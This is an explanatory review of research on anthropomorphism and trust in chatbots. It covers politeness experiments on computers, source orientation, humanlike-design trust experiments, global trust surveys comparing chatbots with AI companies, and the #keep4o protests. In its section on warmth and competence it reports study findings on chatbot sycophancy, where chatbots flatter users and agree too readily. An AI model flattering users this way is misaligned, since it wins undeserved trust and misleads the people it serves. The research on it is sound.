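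A classic 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the feedback than when a third party does. In the experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated its performance on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5. The computer had no face or voice, and it never called itself "I".

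In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment using the original instructions. The study had 132 participants, compared with about 20 in the original comparison. The difference between the groups disappeared, with both giving an average of 5.7.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. Students in the 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, and had rarely used one that praised people. In a later study she mentions, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and felt less intimacy with each conversation. If novelty is the cause, today's chatbots may also lose their social effect within a generation.

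The original effect may also have been smaller than it seemed, because chance can easily produce a big difference between two groups of ten. The replication doesn't show which explanation is right. Heyselaar points out that it may have missed some politeness too, because people used to cloud services might assume that the second computer shares its data with the first, and so be polite on both.

The replication weakens the claim that people respond socially to any computer at all times. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots that talk fluently, remember the user and sympathise, because the experimenters deliberately left such cues out. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is more relevant to such chatbots, and there the cues did make a difference. People may well get used to chatbots, but providers can keep changing the persona, which they did not do with desktop computers.

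### Whom do users think they are talking to?

People who respond socially to a machine might be thinking of a person behind it. A caller who speaks politely to an answering machine is being polite to its owner. If chatbot users were thinking of the company in the same way, they would be unlikely to forget it was there. Researchers use the term *source orientation* for the question of who or what users think is speaking.

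Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two experiments to test whether people respond to a computer itself or to a person they imagine behind it. In the first, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people normally think of the programmers anyway. The second experiment replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and the groups again differed. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself as an independent source.

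The experiment is cleverly designed because it doesn't rely on people's reports of what they had in mind. But it comes from the same research tradition and period as the politeness experiment, so a modern replication would be welcome. It also compared a computer with individual people. A company may be even less likely than a programmer to come to mind, because it is harder to picture, but the experiments did not test that.

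Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves thought that people generally orient themselves to the nearest source. Television viewers respond to the newsreader, not to whoever wrote the news. Solomon and Wash later proposed a model in which a user can be aware of a source without paying attention to it, and in which the possible sources include programmers and organisations. This helps to explain how users can stop paying attention to the company behind a service. Nearly all ChatGPT users could probably say, if asked, that a company runs it, but they have no reason to think about that while describing a row with their sister.

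Interviews show more of what users think, but only what they can put into words. In 2019, the communication researcher Andrea Guzman published interviews with people who used voice assistants on their phones, such as Apple's Siri. The users did not think they were talking to a human. Some felt they were talking to the phone itself, while others felt they were talking to a separate assistant inside it.

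Customers should be more likely to notice the company behind a customer service chatbot, because they find the chatbot on the company's own website and usually have a question about its services. In November 2019, researchers in the Netherlands watched 24 people use such chatbots, then asked them what was "behind this", deliberately not mentioning chatbots. The study included nine chatbots, from organisations such as an online shop, a water company and the police.

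Twenty-two of the 24 concluded that an automated system had answered them, which they variously described as a robot, digital assistant, algorithm, program, computer or server. Most could tell because the answers came so quickly or were standard phrases that missed the point. The other two, women aged 67 and 78, thought a person had answered. One assumed she had been writing to an employee of the water company. The other, who had used the police chatbot, Wout, said she had been talking to "Police officer Wout".

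These two were the only ones who said a representative of the organisation was answering them. They were wrong about the machine, but in a way they were closer to the truth about whom they were dealing with. The others correctly identified the technology, but they described what was answering them as a machine and didn't mention the organisation that had put it there.

When the interviewer pointed to the chatbot's name or picture, people became aware of the organisation again and began to call it "they". One 19-year-old thought "they" wanted customers to feel that customer service was helping them. A 21-year-old was annoyed that "they" had used a photograph of a real person, and said that "they do deceive me". Users can therefore see a humanlike feature as a company's decision, but they often seem to need a prompt. They also started using the chatbots' names. A 64-year-old man who kept talking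 about "Nina" explained that Nina was a computer to him, and that computers can have names too.

These chatbots were clumsy by today's standards, and several people could tell from the mistakes that they were talking to a machine. Current chatbots make such mistakes much less often. They also cover almost any subject, so the conversation seldom reminds people of the company the way a question about a missing parcel does.

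Some rules for a chatbot's character may separate it further from its maker. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec says the assistant should write a critique of OpenAI if a user asks for one, and should remind users who press it to take sides in a debate that its answer may not reflect its developer's view. Users are better off with these rules than with a chatbot that always defends its maker, but the rules may also make the persona look more independent of the company than it is. In another example, the assistant explains that it can't write erotica because it follows OpenAI's policies. A user who mostly hears about the company when the chatbot refuses something could easily come to see the persona as a helpful employee with a strict boss, which would encourage split trust.

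Nobody knows how common that impression is, because researchers have published very little on source orientation towards large language models. Recent studies have mostly examined whether users see a mind in the chatbot, not whether they see a company behind it. Researchers could easily update Sundar and Nass's experiment by giving everyone the same chatbot, but telling half of them that they were talking to the assistant and the other half that they were writing to the company that runs it. If the second group confided less, this would suggest that users normally don't consider the company when they decide what to say.

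## Do people trust a chatbot more when it seems human?

Making a chatbot seem more human does not reliably make people trust it more. Older experiments with robots and self-driving cars suggested that it would, but the largest recent experiment with a chatbot found almost no difference. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as trust. People can think a chatbot is competent without thinking it cares about them, but many studies combined both judgments into a single score.

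### Iris the car and other early experiments

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported an experiment with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter read them a script about its features. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, presented it as female and played the script in a recorded human voice.

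After about six minutes of driving, people rated how safe they felt and how willing they were to give up control. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit theirs. The researchers measured how much each driver's heart rate changed, and students watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled they looked.

On all these measures combined, people trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car. The gap between the two group averages was 0.48 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals vary. This measure is called *Cohen's d*, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Most of the difference came from the drivers' reactions to the crash. In the questionnaire, Iris's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. People with Iris also assigned less blame for the crash, on a combined score for the car, its engineers and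 the company that made it.

Waytz and colleagues explicitly studied trust in competence. To find out whether people thought the car had a humanlike mind, they asked how smart it was and how well it could plan a route, so it is unsurprising that people who rated it highly also trusted its driving. Those who stayed calm in a crash may simply have found the voice soothing, like the cabin crew's manner in Giddens's example, without thinking of Iris as a friend.

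In three experiments in *Almost Human* (De Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. People's trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, especially under greater uncertainty. This resembles McAllister's idea that trust based on feeling can outlast the evidence for it. But when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences between them mostly disappeared. Apparently, a plain computer could keep people's trust about as well by behaving in a humanlike way.

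A later experiment, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tested the idea again with 60 people who had to guess the meaning of 96 foreign words. They got recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust in the advisers fell at different rates, but there was little evidence that seeming human protected any of them from this loss of trust. The sample was small, so the question remains largely open.

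Humanlike features raised trust on average in two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier research. *Talking body*, a paper on voices and bodies in social agents, describes both. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants, and the other covered 108 samples with about 11,000 people who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found mixed results in a handful of experiments, several of which showed no effect or showed one only under certain conditions.

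The older averages may be a poor guide to current chatbots. Iris, for example, was compared with a car that never spoke. Modern chatbots all converse fluently, so even the "machine-like" version in a new experiment is more humanlike than many humanlike machines in the old ones.

### What people notice

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for four or five minutes in their own language, mostly about everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human.

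Afterwards, almost 68% of them rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. Asked about particular qualities, 90% called it intelligent to some degree, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious. The last figure looks startling, but people gave a very different picture when they had to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not:

| What people mentioned | Share of participants |
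|---|---|
| Flow of the conversation | 32.1% |
| Understanding of the user's perspective | 24.4% |
| Speed of response | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth | under 0.5% each |

The percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into these categories and even the human coders who checked a sample often disagreed with each other. But the gap between 32% and less than 0.5% is too wide for this imprecision to matter. Many of the people who rated the chatbot as conscious had probably not thought about whether it was until they saw the questionnaire.

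This fits the idea that people can respond to a chatbot as they would to a person without believing it is one. They seem to be judging its manners. It also affects how to read the finding that 76.2% said they would prefer an AI system more humanlike than the one they had just used. Some of them may want a companion, while others may only want a chatbot that answers at a natural pace and understands what they mean, which they could just as well have called better service.

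The same chatbot seemed more human to people in some countries than in others. Its average rating on a five-point scale was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

### The trust game

For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, and randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the chatbot. Each version combined a humanlike or machine-like presentation with high or low sociability. The humanlike chatbots had a name such as Alex, a human emoji as their picture, an informal tone and a varying response speed, while the machine-like ones had a robot emoji and answered quickly and neutrally. The more sociable chatbots were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted their style to the user's, while the less sociable ones were factual and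 focused on the task.

The version with both sets of humanlike features seemed more human than the version with neither, averaging 0.386 points higher on the five-point scale. It did not seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

The researchers measured trust by what people did in a *trust game*. Each participant received 100 points, which were worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then decided how many to give back. A participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot got 120. She finished with 120 points if the chatbot returned half and 60 if it returned nothing. Sending points fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust because the sender makes herself vulnerable to a decision she can't control.

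People sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). This could mean that the design has no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an *equivalence test* to help distinguish between these explanations. They chose a d of 0.20 as the smallest effect that would interest them, and the data ruled out both an increase and a decrease that large.

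With a d of 0.20, about 58% of people with the humanlike chatbot would send more than the average person with the machine-like one, compared with 50% if the design had no effect. The test doesn't rule out an effect half that size, which would hardly matter to any one user but might matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

The researchers told participants that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points, which is the opposite of benevolence. The game therefore shows only that a humanlike manner did not win people over once they knew the chatbot was acting in its own interest. That is good news, but ordinary users get no such warning. However, the questionnaire measured more generally how much people trusted the chatbot and whether they believed its information, and it showed no significant overall increase either.

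People sent more messages to the humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because the chatbot also wrote more and each side encouraged the other. A company can therefore have a good commercial reason to make its chatbot humanlike even if doing so doesn't increase trust.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues stress that the effects differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design led people to say they trusted the chatbot more, were more likely to use it again and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but no extra warmth lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity because they are more familiar with humanlike machines.

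That explanation is a guess, and the differences are uncertain. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the machine-like one in six countries on six outcomes, which makes 108 comparisons, and chance alone would make about five of them look significant. They call these results exploratory and say they are not drawing firm conclusions about any country, but they still conclude that the risks of humanlike AI depend on culture and that rules should take this into account. That seems to go further than the evidence. Three of the four researchers work at Google, which has its own chatbot. A safer conclusion is that an average across countries could hide opposite effects, and that researchers should check this with larger samples.

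### Does a humanlike chatbot seem to care?

When a survey asks "How much do you trust the AI system?", people have to decide what kind of trust the question is about. Researchers studying workplace software faced this problem before chatbots became common. In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) compared two sets of questions. One set covers benevolence, integrity and ability, as if the technology were a person. The other covers helpfulness, reliability and functionality, which better suit a system such as a calculator.

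In *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, a forerunner of that study, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton compared Facebook with a program that recommends products and with the database software Microsoft Access. They expected the personal questions to best predict people's behaviour with Facebook, the most humanlike of the three, and the system questions to best predict it with Access. Lankton and colleagues later found that trust did have stronger effects on outcomes when measured with a scale that matched how humanlike the technology was. Both sets of questions make sense for a chatbot, because a user may think of it as software that works and also as an adviser who means well. A single trust score can't separate these two views.

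Perceived benevolence is the most relevant judgement for telling whether people trust a service as they would a friend. People have friends who give terrible financial advice or cheat on their taxes, but they rarely stay friends with someone who they think does not care about them. If humanlike design creates this kind of trust, people should come to see the service as more benevolent, even if they don't think it is any better at its job.

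*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern of this kind. The researchers showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant in a panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. They varied whether the assistant performed one task or three and whether it explained its output, and neither change reliably affected trust. But they also asked how much the assistant felt like a person, how intelligent it seemed, and how far people agreed with statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

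In Mao and colleagues' study, people who thought the assistant was more intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence (how much it seemed to be on their side). Among people who thought it was equally intelligent, those who saw it as one standard deviation more humanlike rated its benevolence about a third of a standard deviation higher. Their ratings of its integrity and ability were almost the same.

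This is only a correlation, because the researchers never varied how humanlike the assistant looked. Seeing it as a person may lead people to think that it cares about them, but feeling that it is on their side may also lead them to see it as a person. People who like AI in general may also agree with both kinds of statement. Since everyone answered all the questions in the same survey, we can't tell from the data which came first.

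Ratings of the assistant's benevolence were also lukewarm, averaging 4.14 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, and most people did not think the assistant was much like a person. It had only summarised a post about vaccines, which gave people little reason to think of it as a friend.

### Why correlations and experiments differ

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, provide a useful comparison because they have both kinds of evidence from the same people. They asked 1,256 people to get investment advice from a chatbot, and randomly varied its image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or "bot#156") and its writing style (humanlike or machine-like), making eight versions.

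The chatbot's writing style had the clearest effect on how human it seemed. The photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had none. People did not trust any of the eight versions significantly more than the others, either in competence or emotionally. But people who felt that the chatbot was more human did trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust.

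Reani and colleagues conclude that seeming human increases trust, but their randomized comparison neither confirms nor refutes this. The fully humanlike adviser scored only 0.57 points higher on humanness than the fully machine-like one on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation were due to humanness causing trust, a difference that small would raise emotional trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of that size could easily go undetected with roughly 157 people per version.

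Much the same may be true of the experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Their most humanlike chatbot also raised ratings of humanness by only about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the spread in their first study. Their groups were about four times as large, so their failure to find an effect on trust is stronger evidence. But these experiments compare a slightly more humanlike chatbot with a slightly less humanlike one, so they can't show what would happen if companies made chatbots that hardly seemed human.

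Reani and colleagues also asked how risky it would be to follow the investment advice. People who trusted the adviser's competence more saw less risk, so the researchers argue that seeming human makes advice feel safer by raising trust. But overall, people who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk (a correlation of 0.10), perhaps because some of them felt that a friendly adviser was trying to sell them something.

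Among people who said they knew a lot about finance, trust depended less on how human the adviser seemed. They also saw more risk the more human it seemed, while people who said they knew little showed no clear tendency. If this holds up, a humanlike manner affects trust most among the people least able to judge the advice for themselves. But participants rated their own knowledge, so some who said they knew a lot may have been overconfident.

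### Warmth, competence and flattery

Experiments that vary a chatbot's behaviour more strongly do find effects on trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, mostly of student age, talk to chatbots based on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal levels, and each person in this group tried all nine combinations.

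Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had a larger effect on trust. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of humanlikeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on humanlikeness.

Nearly all of the extra trust came from raising warmth from the minimal to the medium level. A cold chatbot loses some trust, but making an already pleasant one warmer adds very little. This may be why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect, since GPT-4o is quite sociable even when instructed to be factual.

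The other half of the participants used chatbots with different kinds of empathy. A chatbot that showed it understood what the user was thinking and feeling raised trust by about half a point. One that seemed to share the user's feelings did not raise trust, although it seemed more human and people felt slightly closer to it. Because each person used many versions in a row, the differences were probably more obvious than they would be to someone who uses a single chatbot every day.

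Friendliness can also backfire. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) studied *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either full of praise or neutral in tone. The chatbot also either gave both sides throughout or gave only supporting arguments once it knew the user's opinion.

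When the chatbot praised people, they found it less authentic if it also took their side (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it took their side (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). Praise combined with agreement may have made people suspicious, while agreement in a neutral tone may have seemed like an honest opinion.

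Sun and Wang conclude that sycophancy lowers trust when it comes with compliments and raises it when the tone is neutral. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because they report a difference between the groups in authenticity and link that to trust through a statistical model. Participants also barely noticed the difference in friendliness, rating the flattering chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Still, the result is a useful warning against looking only at warmth, because a chatbot that tells people they are right in a neutral tone may win more undeserved trust than a gushing one while seeming less like a friend.

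*CompanionSim* (2026) found a similar dislike of too much friendliness. People judged artificial conversations between users and chatbots. When the chatbots behaved like human companions, people liked them less, trusted their competence less, and even found them less humanlike. But these people were only observing, and someone who dislikes a chatbot's affection for a stranger may feel differently when she is lonely and the chatbot is talking to her.

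A machine doesn't need to be very humanlike for people to trust it too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from a robot. They often changed their minds when it disagreed with them, even though its advice was random and it had said that it could make mistakes. Humanlike social behaviour raised trust modestly, and a humanlike body made little difference. Trust was already high, so humanlike design may have had little room to increase it.

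### Short chats, typed on a screen

Almost all of these experiments lasted for a single session. Conversations lasted about four or five minutes in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, and just under six in Sun and Wang's. Mayer and colleagues proposed that benevolence matters more as two parties get to know each other, so a short experiment tests for friendly trust when it should matter least.

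There is little evidence from longer use. The 2026 review of interaction design describes one study of existing users of a voice assistant, in which those who saw it as more humanlike trusted its integrity more. This is again a correlation, and it involves a different part of trust from the one Mao and colleagues found. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more after adjusting its personality and talking to it. But their study had no comparison group, and people might come to trust any chatbot once they found that it worked.

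The subject of the conversation may matter too. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided sensitive topics, and they warn that people who want medical or financial advice, or comfort in a crisis, may react differently. Kadambi and colleagues give a small reason to doubt this. Their participants did not trust the chatbot more when they talked about relationships or healthy living than when they talked about history or biology, although they found it more human and, in one of the two experiments, felt closer to it. However, these were students discussing topics a researcher had assigned, so they may not have reacted as people in a crisis would.

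What people say about trust can differ from what they do. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* argues that a humanlike appearance may raise stated trust but should not change how people use a system, because a face gives no information about reliability. But with Iris, people's reactions in the crash showed more trust than their answers did. A questionnaire alone could therefore exaggerate the effect of humanlike design or miss it.

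Iris also had a voice, while people in most of the chatbot experiments only typed. *Talking body* cites a study in which a "smiling" voice raised trust and kept it high even when there was evidence that the speaker did not deserve it. If the voices companies now give their chatbots work the same way, text-based experiments will underestimate how much humanlike design affects trust.

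## Do people who trust a chatbot also trust the company behind it?

Most of the experiments on humanlike design measured trust in a chatbot but not in its provider. Several surveys have asked about both. In the most striking one, about half of the participants trusted chatbots and about a third trusted AI companies, so people can apparently distinguish the two when asked. The size of the gap is much less certain, and some surveys found more trust in the companies than in the chatbots.

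### The Global Dialogues

Global Dialogues, an online survey run by a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project, questions about 1,000 people from around 70 countries in each round. The organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* compares how far people trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests with how far they trust AI companies to do what is right. Respondents trusted chatbots more than AI companies in three separate rounds in 2025. Of all the people and institutions in the survey, they trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

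Published figures for trust in chatbots differ, at least partly because they draw on different rounds. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) cover only round 4. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarizes the year.

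| Sample | Trust chatbots | Trust AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4 (May 2025, about 1,050 people) | 58% | 35% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 together (March to August 2025, about 3,100 people) | 50% | not given |
| Index for the whole of 2025 | 55% | about 34% |

The index also gives 58% as the share of people who trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. That looks like a mistake, because in round 4, 58% was the share who trusted chatbots, while 28% trusted elected officials.

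If the 58% and the 50% are both right, only about 46% of people trusted chatbots in the other two pooled rounds. A 12-point difference between samples this large would rarely happen by chance. Opinion may have shifted, or the analysts may have counted the answers differently, so "about half" is a safer summary than any single figure. Round 4's figures for chatbots and companies can still be compared directly because they come from the same group of people.

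We can't tell from these percentages how many people trust both. If 55% trust chatbots and 34% trust the companies, at least 21% must trust chatbots without trusting the companies. At most 62% of those who trust chatbots also trust the companies, and the share could be as low as zero. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that "the same people" who trust AI systems deeply distrust the companies. To show that, it would have to report how individuals answered both questions and separate those who distrust the companies from those who have no view. The data are public, according to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, so other researchers could check.

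The wording of the two questions also matters, because "acting in my best interests" is about benevolence, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, while "doing what is right" is closer to integrity. A novelist could think, without contradiction, that ChatGPT gives her good advice and that OpenAI was wrong to train it on her books. The questions also compare a tool that people use with a whole industry, including companies they have never dealt with.

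People may not even have had benevolence in mind. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, most participants in round 4 did not believe that AI genuinely cares. Many may have meant only that a chatbot gives advice that suits them, which they could equally expect from good software.

The participants were probably keener on chatbots than most people are. In the year-end index, 67% used AI for emotional support at least once a month, while in a much larger survey a few months earlier, about the same share used AI regularly for any purpose. The sample of 1,000 people from 70 countries also averaged only about 14 people per country.

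Even so, the gap counts against the strongest version of Schneier's prediction, in which users lose sight of the company altogether. So does a later round about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for users. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that most participants held the builders primarily accountable, rather than users or regulators. But a question about AI companies reminds people that the companies exist, much as pointing to a chatbot's picture did in the Dutch study of customer service. People may not think of the company while using the chatbot, and then their distrust will do little to restrain them.

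### Surveys that put the companies ahead

The larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne conducted it with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues did, and asked how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. They separately asked how much confidence people had in big technology companies, such as Google and OpenAI, to develop and use AI in the public's best interests.

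Whether people trusted AI more than the companies depends on whether moderate confidence counts as trust. In advanced economies, 39% of people were willing to trust AI, while 30% had high confidence in the companies and another 34% had moderate confidence. AI leads by 9 points if only high confidence counts, which looks like a smaller version of the gap in Global Dialogues, but the companies lead by 25 points if moderate confidence counts too. In emerging economies, 57% trusted AI, while 55% had high confidence in the companies and 29% had moderate confidence, so AI either leads by 2 points or trails by 27.

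*Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), by Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, also reports the opposite gap, with more trust in the industry than in AI. Worldwide, 76% of people trusted the technology sector to do what is right, and only 49% trusted AI. "The technology sector" probably made people think of their phones and laptops as well as chatbots. Edelman's respondents also rated AI in general, which includes software that scores job applications, while Global Dialogues asked about chatbots.

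Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a third kind of comparison, from a 2025 survey of 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. In that survey, 55% of people trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Bias and data protection are different problems, so the gap is weak evidence of whether people trust machines more than companies.

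### ChatGPT and OpenAI

A fairer comparison would ask the same question about a particular chatbot and its provider. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives such figures from Morning Consult, a polling company that asks whether people trust each of thousands of brands to do the right thing. The report uses *net trust*, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

In the United States in spring 2026, ChatGPT had a net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) of +18. On the same question, OpenAI had +9, with 32% trusting it, 23% distrusting it and 44% having no opinion. Much of this gap could be due to familiarity, because people with no opinion pull a brand's net trust towards zero. If everyone had an opinion of ChatGPT, and they split in the same proportions as people with an opinion of OpenAI, ChatGPT would score about +16 without anyone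 trusting it more than OpenAI. But some people have no opinion of ChatGPT either, so familiarity probably explains only part of the gap.

Laughlin's report also gives a reason to doubt comparisons with "AI companies" in general. In a separate survey of 1,048 American adults in May 2026 about whom they trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of −14. Yet Americans on balance trusted OpenAI when asked about it by name. The wording differed here too, but if naming a company makes people trust it more, Global Dialogues overstates how much users distrust the companies behind their own chatbots.

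The British figures also set trust in a chatbot against dislike of AI companies as a group. ChatGPT's net trust in Britain was +11 in April 2026. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants that autumn. People may well like the product more than the industry, but these figures don't show whether they distrust OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

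Falling trust has not stopped people from using chatbots. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands in the United States peaked at about 12 in October 2025 and dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. More people took up chatbots over the same months, and by April 49% of Americans said they used them, up from 31% in May 2024. In June, ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) described people asking chatbots about their own health while remaining sceptical of AI companies.

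These are national trends, so they don't show that any particular person lost trust and kept using a chatbot. New users may be people whose trust never fell, and some employees use a chatbot because their manager expects it. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that customers will restrain AI companies by leaving the ones they distrust.

### Does trust spread from one to the other?

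In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people with more confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI also tended to trust AI systems more, with a correlation of 0.54. In the researchers' statistical model of four possible influences on trust, the strongest was a combination of this confidence and a belief that current laws make AI safe, with a weight of 0.62. The weights for the other three were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks.

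That makes it unlikely that most people judge AI entirely separately from the institutions around it. But these institutions included governments, universities and hospitals as well as technology companies, so the result is only partly about providers. The researchers also assumed that confidence in institutions leads to trust in AI, but good experiences with AI might instead lead people to think better of the organisations that use it.

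Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. They asked about trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and in ChatGPT, using McAllister's distinction between trust based on evidence and trust based on feeling. People with more trust in institutions felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was weaker among people with less institutional trust.

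This suggests that institutional trust and personal trust may be less separate in practice than in theory. Confidence in regulators might make a chatbot feel more like a friend, even though its warmth doesn't come from them. However, Huang and colleagues measured trust in systems of governance, not in the company that makes DeepSeek. Patriotism could also raise both kinds of trust, and most of the participants were young. The researchers also review earlier studies in which people who trusted their government were more willing to trust its AI services, including chatbots.

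A trusted brand might help its chatbot in the same way. In Japan, Google's search engine is the most trusted brand that Morning Consult tracks, and Laughlin thinks this gives Google's chatbot Gemini an advantage. Gemini has been gaining quickly on ChatGPT there, but by spring 2026 it had only matched it, even though ChatGPT's maker has no comparable history with Japanese consumers. People will also trust a chatbot whose maker they hardly know.

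For Schneier's worry, it matters more whether trust spreads from the chatbot to the company than the other way around. The experiment with Iris, the talking car, is weak evidence that it does, because Iris's drivers assigned less blame for a crash. But the blame score combined the car, its engineers and its maker, so we can't tell whether drivers blamed the company less or only the car.

The Collective Intelligence Project concludes from its figures that "Trust doesn't transfer to developers", but trust in a chatbot could raise trust in the company behind it by several points and still leave the company far less trusted than the chatbot.

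### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a popular model that many users regarded as a friend, was a test of whom they would blame for its loss. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access immediately. Thousands protested, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

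Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another user wrote "I lost Solace today", apparently naming the persona rather than the product.

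The posts came from only 381 accounts, out of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, and people who join a campaign to save a chatbot are likely to be unusually fond of it. Some may also have exaggerated their grief for an audience. The posts are therefore more useful for learning how attached users think about the company than for estimating how common such attachment is.

Many of the protesters mourned the model and blamed OpenAI. One asked others not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". This user blamed the company but neither model, which is a clear case of split trust. Another protester saw the same fault in the company and its new chatbot, accusing OpenAI of a condescending arrogance "every bit as nauseating as GPT-5".

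Other protesters sounded like ordinary dissatisfied customers. One wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Lai found that posts about the loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and calls this loss a key catalyst of the protest. But the posts can show only a correlation, as Lai acknowledges.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied a longer stretch of the protest, using GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 by subject. OpenAI's response, and whether users could trust the company, was among the largest themes. Users had specific grievances by then. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had also had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of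 GPT-5, and a member of its technical staff later posted that they hoped GPT-4o "dies soon".

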